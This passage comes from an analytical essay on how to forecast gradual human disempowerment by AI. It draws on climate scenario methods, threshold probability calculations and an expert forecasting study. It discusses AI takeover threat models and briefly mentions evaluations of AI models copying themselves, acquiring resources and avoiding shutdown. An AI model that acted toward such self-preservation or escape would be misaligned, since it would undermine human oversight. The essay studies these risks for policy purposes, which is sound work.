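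The lead authors also had a practical reason for caution. IPCC (2007) reports their unanimous view that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass review. This explains why the IPCC, which works by consensus, published no probabilities, but individual researchers still published theirs.

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people change their behaviour in response to information about the future, which makes that behaviour very hard to predict. If a forecast of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, it helps prevent that warming. A forecast that voters will lose control of policy could likewise lead people to prevent that loss. A forecaster can avoid the problem by assuming no new policies, as the scenarios of 2000 did, but a reader who wants to know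 what will happen still has to estimate how likely new policies are.

### Wigley and Raper's calculation

The IPCC's 2001 assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without probabilities. The top of the range had been 3.5°C in the previous assessment, so the new figure attracted a lot of attention. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, published later that year, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper calculated how likely different parts of this range were.

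They considered uncertainty in emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, the cooling effect of airborne particles, and how quickly heat mixes into the deep ocean. Because the IPCC had not said which emissions scenario was most likely, they gave equal weight to each of the 35 they used. Climate sensitivity is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. They assumed a 90% chance that it lay between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with a median of 2.6°C.

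They then divided the range of values for climate sensitivity into 25 equally probable parts, and the range for each of the last three factors into five. They ran a simple climate model once for every combination, which took 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 simulations.

| Warming from 1990 | 5% chance of less than | Median | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.48°C | 0.80°C | 1.17°C |
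| To 2070 | 1.29°C | 2.17°C | 3.34°C |
| To 2100 | 1.68°C | 3.06°C | 4.87°C |

On these assumptions, the chance that warming by 2100 would exceed the IPCC's upper figure of 5.8°C was 0.6%, and the chance that it would fall below 1.4°C was 1.7%. Extreme results were rare because they required several factors to be extreme in the same direction. The IPCC's range did not show how unlikely these results were.

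The weak point is the equal weighting, which, as with a scenario grid, made the result depend on which scenarios the teams had chosen to write. Of the original 40, 13 explored different assumptions about energy technology. Wigley and Raper weighted the scenarios equally, as Schneider had predicted users would, and wrote that the assumption needed further investigation.

The estimated chance of extreme warming depends on how much weight each emissions scenario gets. As an invented example, suppose warming has a 30% chance of exceeding 4°C in high-emission scenarios and a 5% chance in low-emission ones. If half the scenarios are of each kind, weighting them equally gives an overall chance of 17.5%. Someone who thinks the high-emission futures have only a 20% chance of happening would get 10%.

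Wigley and Raper also noted that governments might reduce ozone pollution for health reasons, which would lower the highest projections, and that severe warming might slow the economic growth the scenarios assumed. They added that their model left out sudden changes in the climate, which would widen the range. The IPCC reports a separate estimate by Reilly and colleagues, with a 90% range of 1.1–4.5°C. The two calculations overlap a great deal and both make 5.8°C look very unlikely, so they were useful even though neither gave a definitive probability.

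### Testing policies against many futures

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, proposed an alternative to the usual method, which they call "predict-then-act". In the usual method, analysts estimate the probabilities of different futures and then choose the policy with the best average result. In the alternative, analysts start with a policy, simulate how it performs in thousands of possible futures, and sort these into ones where it does well and ones where it does badly. They then look for cheap ways to protect the policy against the bad ones.

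This method uses probability at the end, when analysts can work out how likely severe climate damage would have to be before another policy became the better choice. A minister then only has to decide whether the true probability is above or below that level, as with the $1 billion measure against slow decline.

Lempert and colleagues don't claim their method is objective, since analysts still choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to test. They concede that the usual method is probably more useful when scientists understand a problem well or when there are few ways to protect against several dangers at once. Of the methods climate researchers have proposed, theirs may be the easiest to apply to slow decline, because people who disagree about how likely the decline is can still agree on which policies would fail if it happened.

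### Detailed storylines and overconfidence

In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, the engineer Morgan sets out an objection that he and David Keith made in 2008. Morgan thinks detailed storylines often narrow people's view of the future, though planners hope that presenting several will widen it. The more detail a storyline has, the more probable it seems, and the harder it is to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Someone who has read four detailed accounts of the world's energy use in 2100 may therefore underestimate how far actual use could differ from all four.

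Morgan also objects to the use of scenarios for persuasion. He quotes Larry Gregory, who ran the cable television experiment, advising practitioners that scenarios can make clients expect an event more strongly and commit them to a course of action. Morgan finds this claim troubling and almost certainly true.

He proposes instead that a team start with the quantity that matters. The team lists everything that could make it high, then everything that could make it low, and revises both lists after criticism. It can then give probabilities to ranges of values, such as a 20% chance that emissions in 2100 are more than double today's.

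Some evidence supports the complaint that scenario ranges are too narrow. One of Morgan's doctoral students used past errors to calculate how uncertain the US Energy Information Administration's coal forecasts should be, and the resulting range was considerably wider than that of the agency's own scenarios. This does not show that vivid storytelling made the agency's range too narrow, since assuming that existing trends will continue can have the same effect. Morgan's claim about detail rests mainly on psychological research of the kind Tversky and Kahneman began.

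### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, completed in 2014, used four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each pathway's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Human activity had caused a forcing of about 2.3 watts per square metre by 2011. According to *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017), researchers intended the pathways to cover the full plausible range of future forcing. The researchers did not assign probabilities to the pathways.

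RCP8.5, the highest of the RCPs, was extreme even for a world without climate policy. When researchers chose it, roughly nine in ten published scenarios of such a world had lower emissions. RCP8.5 was based on a revised version of A2, the scenario family that Schneider had considered least likely.

Many readers nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. Modelling teams had designed the other three pathways to stabilise or reduce forcing, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for studies comparing outcomes with and without climate policy. Its strong warming also made effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. Researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", which most people take to mean what will happen if nothing changes.

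In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to present RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions pathway, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, although coal use had hardly grown for several years and clean energy was becoming cheaper. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They accepted that researchers could still use the pathway to study extreme risks.

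Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, noting that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it closely. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions, which drive the pathway's later growth, were already falling below it. The match was also weak evidence about 2100 because the pathways differ little in their early years. *AI 2027* has the same problem because its early events fit both of its endings.

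The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's warning that users would supply their own probabilities. A published estimate of, say, 10% would have made the pathway harder to describe as business as usual. But nobody knows what experts would have said in 2011, and they might have overestimated future coal use too. Even without a probability, a clearer label such as "very high emissions" would have prevented some of the confusion.

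The criticism is more about one path to high warming than about high warming itself. Warming of 4 or 5°C is less likely if coal use does not grow fivefold, but it could still happen if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming releases large amounts of carbon from soils and forests.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published a draft of the newest scenario set in 2025 and the final version in 2026. The set has seven scenarios. They judge that the emissions in the old top scenario are now implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. Their new high scenario has lower emissions and explores what could happen if countries weakened their present policies. They also revised the low end because emissions in the 2020s have been too high to match many of the old low scenarios.

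These revisions make plausibility depend on current evidence, so a scenario can become implausible as the world changes. The new set still includes no estimate of how likely its high scenario is. Some institutions want such estimates, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) shows.

Judging plausibility by current trends can lead scenario writers to leave out what later happens. In *hits and misses*, an article from the US think tank AEI, a critic calls the continued use of RCP8.5 a scandal. But he also points out that the world has installed solar panels far faster than the International Energy Agency's scenarios projected, and suggests that open "what if?" scenarios may sometimes be more useful than ones that seem plausible today.

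### Shepherd's physical storylines

The atmospheric scientist Theodore Shepherd developed a different kind of storyline, which describes physical events instead of societies. He and his colleagues defined it in 2018 as a physically consistent account of past events, or of plausible future ones, with no probability assigned in advance.

Their method helps when scientists understand one part of a problem much better than another. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a given storm will usually bring more rain in a warmer world. Model results differ much more on whether the weather patterns that produce such storms will become more common in a particular region. Researchers therefore take a plausible pattern as given, often one that has already caused a disaster, and ask what it would do in a warmer climate.

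By the chain rule, the chance of a flood from such a pattern is the chance that the pattern occurs times the chance that it then causes a flood. A storyline study estimates how warming changes the second factor and does not address the first. Suppose the pattern has a 10% chance of occurring in any year and causes a flood 20% of the time, so the yearly chance of a flood is 2%. If warming raises the 20% to 30% and the pattern stays as common as before, the yearly chance rises to 3%. If the pattern also becomes half as common, the yearly chance falls to 1.5%.

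Someone who reads only the storyline could therefore believe that flooding will become more frequent when it will actually become rarer. But city engineers can still use the storyline to check whether their drains would cope with the storm, without knowing the probability of the weather pattern.

Researchers could study slow decline in a similar way. They could suppose that wages fall by half and work out what would happen to tax revenue, without estimating how likely such a fall is. Officials would learn where the state is vulnerable, but not how much to spend on protecting it.

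### The Hamburg assessments

Researchers at the University of Hamburg have tried to judge whether a social change is plausible without assigning it a probability. The 2021 edition of their *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* assesses whether the world could plausibly reach deep decarbonisation, meaning net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, by 2050. The team examined ten social drivers, including UN climate negotiations, regulation, protests, lawsuits, corporate behaviour and consumption. For each, they considered its recent direction, what helped or hindered it, and whether it was strong enough to support the goal.

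They concluded that deep decarbonisation by 2050 was not plausible. The 2023 edition reached the same conclusion and therefore also found it implausible that the world would limit warming to 1.5°C. Most of the drivers supported lower emissions, but not strongly enough, while corporate behaviour and consumption worked against them.

This method is stricter than intuitive logics, because a future can fail the test even if each step towards it is possible. Critics can also check the team's reasons and dispute specific ones, for example if they think it underestimated climate lawsuits. A similar study of slow decline could assess whether tax systems, unions, courts, elections and the ownership of AI companies are each becoming better or worse at protecting people's influence.

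The verdict is still partly a judgement of probability. People who call a change possible but not plausible presumably think it unlikely, but a reader cannot tell whether they mean a 1% or a 15% chance. The verdict is also hard to prove wrong, because it describes current conditions. If the world reached net zero by 2050, the team could reply that the drivers had changed after 2023.

### What climate researchers can measure

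Climate researchers have an agreed measure for their forecasts, the average surface temperature, which they calculate from thermometer readings around the world. By the mid-2020s the world had warmed by roughly three quarters of a degree since 1990, which is consistent with Wigley and Raper's range of about 0.5–1.2°C by 2030. This is little evidence of whether they weighted the scenarios well, because the choice of scenario has only a small effect on warming by 2030, but it is a real test that their model could have failed. People who argue about human influence have no agreed measure. One person could count votes that change policy, another could count the share of income that goes to workers, and they might disagree about whether a country had declined at all.

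Climate researchers can also test their models against the past, for example by checking whether a model reproduces the cooling after a volcanic eruption. Lempert and colleagues describe an estimate of climate sensitivity made by matching a model to temperatures since 1856. That estimate had a wider range than the IPCC's, so even well-tested physics leaves a lot of uncertainty. Researchers have no similar model for estimating how much influence voters lose when the share of tax revenue from wages falls by ten percentage points.

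Emissions were the only one of Wigley and Raper's five sources of uncertainty that depended mainly on future social choices, and the only one for which they had no better method than weighting the scenarios equally. Nearly every input to a forecast of slow decline would also depend mainly on such choices.

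## What a probability can refer to when decline has no decisive event

A climate researcher can forecast a temperature, but a forecaster who wants to give slow decline a probability first has to choose what the probability refers to, such as an index of human influence reaching a certain level or a panel giving a certain verdict. This choice can change the forecast from "unlikely" to "likely" even if the forecaster expects the same things to happen.

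### Trends and jumps

The mathematics behind Dark Speculation, in which underwriters price catastrophe stories that other people have written, separates sudden losses from slow ones. Carpenter and colleagues write the running total of gains and losses from one type of risk after t years as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N).

The first term is a steady trend, and the second is noise made up of many small random movements. Each Z is the loss from one sudden catastrophe, called a jump, and N is the number of catastrophes so far.

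The underwriters estimate the frequency and size of the jumps, but not the trend or the noise. Carpenter and colleagues leave out the slowly changing parts of the risk "by intention and assumption". In their model, everyone has the same fixed expectation about those parts, and storytelling doesn't change it. They see this separation as an advantage because it lets regulators concentrate on the surprises that they think pose the greatest danger.

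Gradual disempowerment seems to belong in the trend, since people lose influence through many ordinary decisions about hiring, buying and delegating. This is an inference, because Carpenter and colleagues don't classify it. They cite the paper by Kulveit and colleagues only when they concede that catastrophes can trigger one another, as when damage to power grids disrupts financial markets. If the inference is right, an agency could follow the procedure for decades without ever revising its estimate of slow decline.

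The procedure works only if decline happens in jumps. Suppose an index of human influence stands at 100 today. In one world, a disaster lowers the index by 20 points about once every 20 years. In another, the index falls by 1 point every year. Both worlds lose an average of 1 point a year. An underwriter in the first world can estimate the chance of a disaster at about 5% a year, and others can check that estimate by counting disasters, but the second world has no disasters to count.

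The model also treats the trend and the jumps as independent, which is doubtful for slow decline. In Kasirzadeh's story, years of small damage make society fragile, so an attack on the power grid does far more harm than it would have done earlier. Jumps could also affect the trend. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush to provide emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's share in the economy shrinks unnoticed. Its story is set around 2049, so nobody can test it yet. But if governments behave this way, an agency that reports only on sudden catastrophes could make slow decline worse by drawing attention away from it.

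### How a threshold turns a trend into an event

A forecaster can turn a trend into an event by choosing a level and asking whether a measure will cross it. Kalshi's contract on the Citrini scenario does this with labour's share of national income, which has to drop below 50% in at least one quarter. The crossing has a date and a yes-or-no answer, even if nothing else happens on that date.

Suppose the index of human influence falls by 1 point a year on average, with random movements that have a standard deviation of 5 points over one year. These movements partly cancel out, so their standard deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches 5 × √25 = 25 points after 25 years. There are no jumps. By a standard result about such processes, the probability that the index falls by at least a points at some time within T years is

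P = Φ[(mT − a) / (s√T)] + e^(2ma/s²) × Φ[(−mT − a) / (s√T)].

Here m is the average yearly fall (1 point), s is the yearly standard deviation (5 points), and Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. The first term is the chance that the index is down by at least a points when the period ends. The second is the chance that the index crosses that threshold earlier but ends the period above it.

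For a fall of 20 points within 25 years, the two terms are 58% and 18%, for a total of 76%. For a fall of 50 points, they are 16% and 7%, for a total of 23%. If two people agree about everything that will happen to this society, but one counts a 20-point loss as disempowerment and the other requires a 50-point loss, the first should call disempowerment likely and the second should call it unlikely.

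The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and trends.

| Fall at some time within 25 years | No trend | Average fall of 1 point a year | Average fall of 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| 20 points | 42% | 76% | 95% |
| 30 points | 23% | 57% | 87% |
| 50 points | 5% | 23% | 59% |

The probability depends on the trend and the period as well as the threshold. If the losses reinforce one another, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the index would fall faster over time, and a calculation that assumes a constant trend would understate the decline in later decades. With a constant trend of 1 point a year, the chance of a 50-point fall is 23% within 25 years, 63% within 50 years and 92% within a century.

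Crossing a threshold is weak evidence of a trend. Even if human influence had no tendency to decline, random movements would give the index a 42% chance of falling by 20 points at some time in the 25 years. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the index is trending down by 1 point a year and a 90% chance that it has no trend. If she learns only that the index fell by 20 points at some time in that period, she should raise her 10% to about 17%. If she learns instead that it fell by 50 points, she should raise it to about 36%.

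Estimating the trend itself also takes a long time. The error in an estimate of the yearly trend has a standard deviation of 5/√T, which is 1 point after 25 years, as large as the trend. The trend would be twice as large as this error, a common standard for taking a result seriously, only after 100 years. By then the index would on average have fallen to zero. More frequent measurements wouldn't help, because in this model the best estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last values. If the index were steadier, with a yearly standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, four years would be enough. Indicators with little random variation would therefore give earlier warning of slow decline.

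A threshold event also differs from the outcome that writers on slow decline fear, because a fall can be reversed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on how AI could cause a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. In the example, if the downward trend of 1 point a year continued forever, the index would have a 20% chance of ever returning to 100 after a 20-point fall, and about a 2% chance after a 50-point fall. But if people stopped the trend after either fall, random movements alone would eventually bring the index back, although this could take centuries. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether people can still change the trend, which the index doesn't measure.

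Forecasters can avoid choosing a threshold by giving probabilities for the whole range of values, as Wigley and Raper did for warming. In the example, the index has a median of 75 after 25 years and a 90% chance of being between 34 and 116. Readers can then apply whatever threshold they think matters, although this approach still requires an index.

### The missing index

There is no agreed measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of popular works created mainly by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts and policymaking,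 how much democratic procedures still affect results, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it.

These indicators would be useful separately, but combining them requires weights. Suppose that by 2050 an economic score has fallen from 100 to 60, a cultural score to 70 and a political score to 95. With equal weights, the combined index is 75, a fall of 25 points. Someone who thinks that political control matters most might give it 60% of the weight and the other two scores 20% each, which makes the index 83, a fall of 17 points. Both versions use the same data, but only the first crosses a 20-point threshold. A third person might argue that people who lose control of any one system soon lose the rest, so only the lowest score should count and the fall is 40 points. Further measurement of these scores would not show which weights are right, because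 the weights express what people think matters and how they think society works.

Some of the indicators also measure delegation, which isn't the same as lost influence. A shop owner who lets software set her prices has lost little influence if she can switch it off tomorrow. Sienicki and Sienicki make this distinction, pointing out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A better indicator might record how often people take decisions back from AI and what they have to give up to do so. Even this would be ambiguous, because people who never take a decision back might be unable to, or might be content with the arrangement.

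An official index could also stop working once people used it, like the proxies in Christiano's story. If a government promised that people would make more than 70% of decisions, companies could pay employees to approve AI recommendations without reading them. The index would hold steady while people's influence declined. Using several indicators that are hard to manipulate together would make this more difficult, but it would also bring back the problem of how to weight them.

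Sienicki and Sienicki face the same difficulty with the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them. They write the gap as a subtraction, but warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the formula is only conceptual shorthand. The index used in the calculations above is also conceptual shorthand. It shows how an answer depends on a threshold, but 76% and 23% are not estimates for the real world.

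### The vagueness of "disempowered"

Even with a perfect index, people could disagree about when to call a society disempowered. The word is vague, with clear cases at both ends and borderline cases between them. A population that can't change any law is disempowered, and one that regularly replaces its government and gets the policies it voted for is not. Between the two, losing 1 point in a single year doesn't seem enough to make a society disempowered. Yet a 50-point threshold would classify societies at 50.1 and 49.9 differently.

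Vagueness differs from uncertainty. Someone uncertain about next year's unemployment rate will know the answer once the figure is published. But a person who could see every event of the next 25 years might still not know whether to describe people as disempowered. The question of whether people will be disempowered therefore fails forecasters' clairvoyance test.

A single probability can hide uncertainty about what a word means. Suppose a forecaster accepts all the assumptions behind the index but can't decide whether disempowerment means a 20-point or a 50-point fall. If she gives each meaning equal weight, she averages their probabilities, 76% and 23%, and reports about 49%. She is just as unsure what the word means as what will happen, and no evidence about AI could settle the meaning. Someone who sees only the 49% might think she is unsure only about what will happen.

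Reporting both figures would be more informative. There is a 23% chance of a fall large enough to count as disempowerment under both meanings, and a 76% chance of a fall that counts under at least one. The 53-point gap comes from how the word is defined. An official can then ask which loss would matter for her decision. If she is designing a replacement for income tax, the useful threshold might be the point at which tax on wages no longer pays for schools and hospitals, and she can forecast that without defining disempowerment.

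### Judges who may have changed

Forecasters often settle vague questions by asking a panel to judge the result. This works for many questions, but in a story of slow decline the judges change too, like the misled investors in Christiano's account. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to shape the culture from which people get their ideas of a good life. The decline that a panel in 2050 was supposed to detect might therefore have affected its judgement, leading it to say that people are still in control.

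This would distort forecasts made today. Suppose the true chance of disempowerment by 2050 is 30%, and a panel would recognise it only half the time and never report it falsely. The panel then has a 15% chance of reporting disempowerment. A forecaster who believes the danger is 30% should still answer 15% if she wants a good score, because she is scored against the panel's report. Readers who take her answer as the probability of disempowerment will underestimate it by half, and her good score will seem to confirm the lower figure.

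However, a change in judgement isn't always a mistake. Someone who grew a family's food in 1800 might regard a person who depends on supermarkets as helpless. Most people today would reasonably disagree, since they gave up one kind of control and gained others. People in 2050 might similarly think that letting AI draft their laws frees them for things they care about more. An observer from today couldn't dismiss this view just because it is unfamiliar, or accept it just because people sincerely hold it, since manipulated people would be sincere too.

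One partial solution is to write the criteria now and base them on what people can do instead of how they feel. For example, the panel could check whether any national government had reversed a major decision by an AI system in the previous five years after citizens objected. It could also check whether laws most voters supported had passed about as often as laws most voters opposed, which would suggest that voters' opinions made little difference. Such criteria stop the panel from changing its standards, but they also prevent it from learning that the original standards were poor. The panel would still depend on records, and AI systems might by then produce most of them.

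### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a forecast depends on the chosen outcome and period. It describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

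The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years, and here the medians were much closer, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The participants hadn't persuaded one another. They were answering a different question, because the list of outcomes had grown along with the period:

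| | Question about 2100 | Question about the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that count | Human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years | Human extinction, a 50% fall in population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10 |
| Sceptics' median | 0.12% | 30% |
| Concerned group's median | 20% | 40% |

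The gap closed much more as a ratio than in percentage points. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for 2100 but only 1.3 times theirs for the longer period. The difference between the estimates halved, from about 20 percentage points to 10.

Both the longer period and the broader outcomes could have raised the sceptics' answers. Some evidence suggests that time mattered. One sceptic said his view of the danger would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The researchers also asked when participants would agree that AI had become the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

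The index of human influence shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose one person expects it to fall by 2 points a year and another expects half a point, with the same random movements as before. The first gives a 50-point fall within 25 years a probability of 59%, and the second gives it 11%. If both trends continued for 1,000 years, both people would put the probability of such a fall in that period above 99%. Someone who hears only the short-term forecasts would think the two people disagree about whether humans will lose their influence, when they disagree about how fast. This is still a large disagreement for policy, because people who expect the loss in 2450 have centuries to prevent it.

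None of these figures is an estimate of gradual disempowerment. Neither definition of catastrophe would cover a prosperous and contented population that couldn't influence its own future. The question about the main force in the world comes closer, but it doesn't require the change to be gradual, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants might not consider such a change bad. The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, acknowledges that the study's definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

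Some of the study's questions also depended on who judged the answer. Participants had to name the year by which they would agree that AI had displaced people, so a sceptic who answered 2450 was predicting their own opinion more than four centuries ahead. Another question asked whether researchers would demonstrate that AI models in different fields pursue goals such as acquiring resources. One participant called their own forecast essentially meaningless because it depended so heavily on "who's judging". For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. This may be sensible, since experts who change their minds have often learned something, but a group that relies on its own members' opinions to detect danger could miss a decline that affected all of them in the same way.

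Signs that could be checked by 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100. One of the most informative was whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7. Faster economic growth in the United States would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Economic signs might matter much more for a forecast of slow decline, because changes in wages and taxes are early steps in that story but only loosely connected to human extinction.

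The medians can't represent experts in general, because there were 22 participants and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. The institute found the concerned group through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The study is better evidence of the ways intelligent people can disagree after a long discussion than of the size of the danger.

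### Which decisions need a number

Scenarios and probabilities help with different parts of a decision. A scenario describes a mechanism, which officials can use to identify where they could intervene and which warning signs to watch for. If governments stop listening to citizens because they no longer need tax revenue from them, spreading the ownership of AI companies widely and taxing the income could keep governments dependent on their citizens. Officials can also test other policies against the scenario. An otherwise promising plan to pay every household a fixed income from AI profits could fail in a future where politicians no longer fear losing elections and can cut the payments.

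Probabilities let officials compare dangers, and they leave a record that people can check. Most of the institute's shorter-term questions should be answered by 2030, which will show whose forecasts were better. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much anyone should then trust the same forecasters about 2100.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn uses "belief" for the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and "plausibility" for 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Scenario planners don't usually use "plausibility" in this numerical sense. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you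 know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn points out that the concerned group's 25% could rest on very different amounts of evidence. One expert might have strong evidence on both sides, 0.25 for a catastrophe and 0.75 against it, with no ignorance left over. Another might have almost no evidence, 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with the remaining 0.996 being ignorance. Both can report 25%, since a quarter of the evidence each has is for a catastrophe. A government has a much better reason to fund research if it hears from the second expert than if it hears from the first.

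This improves on a bare percentage, especially for slow decline, where so much is unknown, but it helps less when an official has to decide now. For the second expert, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. The $1 billion measure from earlier breaks even at a 5% probability of decline, which lies inside that range, so the official still has to judge whether the probability is more likely to be above or below 5%.

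Decisions therefore differ in how much they require of a forecast:

| Decision | What a scenario contributes | What probability it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which statistics to collect | Signs that would appear early | None, if collecting them is cheap |
| Whether a proposed law has a hidden weakness | A future in which to test it | None to find the weakness, but a rough one to decide how much to pay to fix it |
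| Whether to buy protection that helps only if decline happens | What the protection has to prevent | Whether the chance is above or below the break-even point |
| How to divide a budget between slow decline and other dangers | Measures that might work | A rough figure for each danger |
| How far an index should fall before the government acts | Which index to watch | The chance that decline is under way, together with the costs of acting too early and too late |

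When all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point, people can stop arguing about the number. A sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". Whether this is right depends on the measure. If a $1 billion measure would prevent $1 trillion of harm, the break-even point is 0.1%, and both estimates justify it. If it would prevent only $20 billion, the break-even point is 5%, and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

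Dividing a budget requires more, because money spent on slow decline can't be spent on anything else. Suppose the government can afford either the measure against slow decline or a pandemic measure that costs the same and would prevent $100 billion of harm if a pandemic occurred. If the chance of decline is 10% and the chance of a pandemic is 3%, the first measure prevents $2 billion of harm on average and the second prevents $3 billion. The official should then choose the pandemic measure, even though decline is more likely. If the chance of decline were 20%, she should choose the measure against decline. She couldn't work out which of these situations she was in from two plausible stories.

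The hardest case may be the one that scenario planners favour, in which a government waits for a warning sign before it acts. Someone has to decide how strong the sign should be. Suppose the government can choose to act after a fall of either 20 or 50 points in the index of human influence, and that the index either declines by 1 point a year or has no trend. The 20-point trigger would detect a real decline within 25 years 76% of the time, compared with 23% for the 50-point trigger. But it would also give a false alarm 42% of the time if there was no decline, compared with 5%. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of decline should prefer the 20-point trigger only if missing a real decline would be at least six and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she should prefer it even if missing a decline would be somewhat less bad than a false alarm.

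## Accounts of gradual disempowerment examined step by step

Convincing stories about gradual disempowerment don't prove the argument for it, and the argument could still be right if none of the stories comes true. Estimating the danger requires judging the argument separately from the stories, by asking what supports each step.

Kulveit and colleagues list six claims, which amount to four premises:

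1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI removes that need.
3. When people lose influence over one of these systems, they lose more influence over the others.
4. Nobody can easily stop the process.

If all four are true, people will probably lose the ability to direct their societies and will not get it back. The conclusion doesn't depend on AI companions, automated police or any other particular part of the story.

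Some details in these stories are evidence, meaning facts that are true independently of the story. Others describe mechanisms, which are reasons to expect one event to cause another. The rest are colour, which helps readers picture a future but gives them no reason to expect it.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, gave an example in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He imagined a family living in luxury on an acre of land. The government comes to see them as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings. The story illustrates how land becomes more expensive to reserve for people as machines find more productive uses for it, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

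Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, want writers to start from conditions that already exist, such as the international contest over computer chips. This is good advice and fits the conjunction rule, because a detail that is already true has a probability of 1 and adding it doesn't make the story less probable. They also complain that almost none of the papers considers the social conditions on which AI depends. They searched for papers in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs. The complaint applies less to that paper because taxes, wages and elections are central to it.

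### What supports each premise

| Premise | Evidence | Mechanism | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States with large oil revenues tend to be less responsive to citizens | People can bargain with a ruler who needs their taxes, work or military service | The farmers, shippers and baristas who provide a cup of coffee |
| AI removes the need | AI already does some creative and office work well | Companies and countries that rely on people lose to rivals that rely on AI | Humans living like cattle on an industrial farm |
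| Losses reinforce one another | Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence laws and attitudes | AI companies use profits to gain political influence, which brings more profits | People caught up in cultural battles between machines |
| Nobody can easily stop it | Countries already compete to develop AI | Limits on AI are costly, so companies and countries have a reason to evade them | The family on its acre |

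The premise with the most evidence is that institutions serve people because they need them. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped both countries become democracies after two generations.

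None of these cases shows what happens when a state needs nobody. Even an oil-rich autocracy needs people to staff its police. History may therefore show the direction of the effect but not its size. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the need that helped create them. But Norway still depends on its people's work, so it isn't a full test either.

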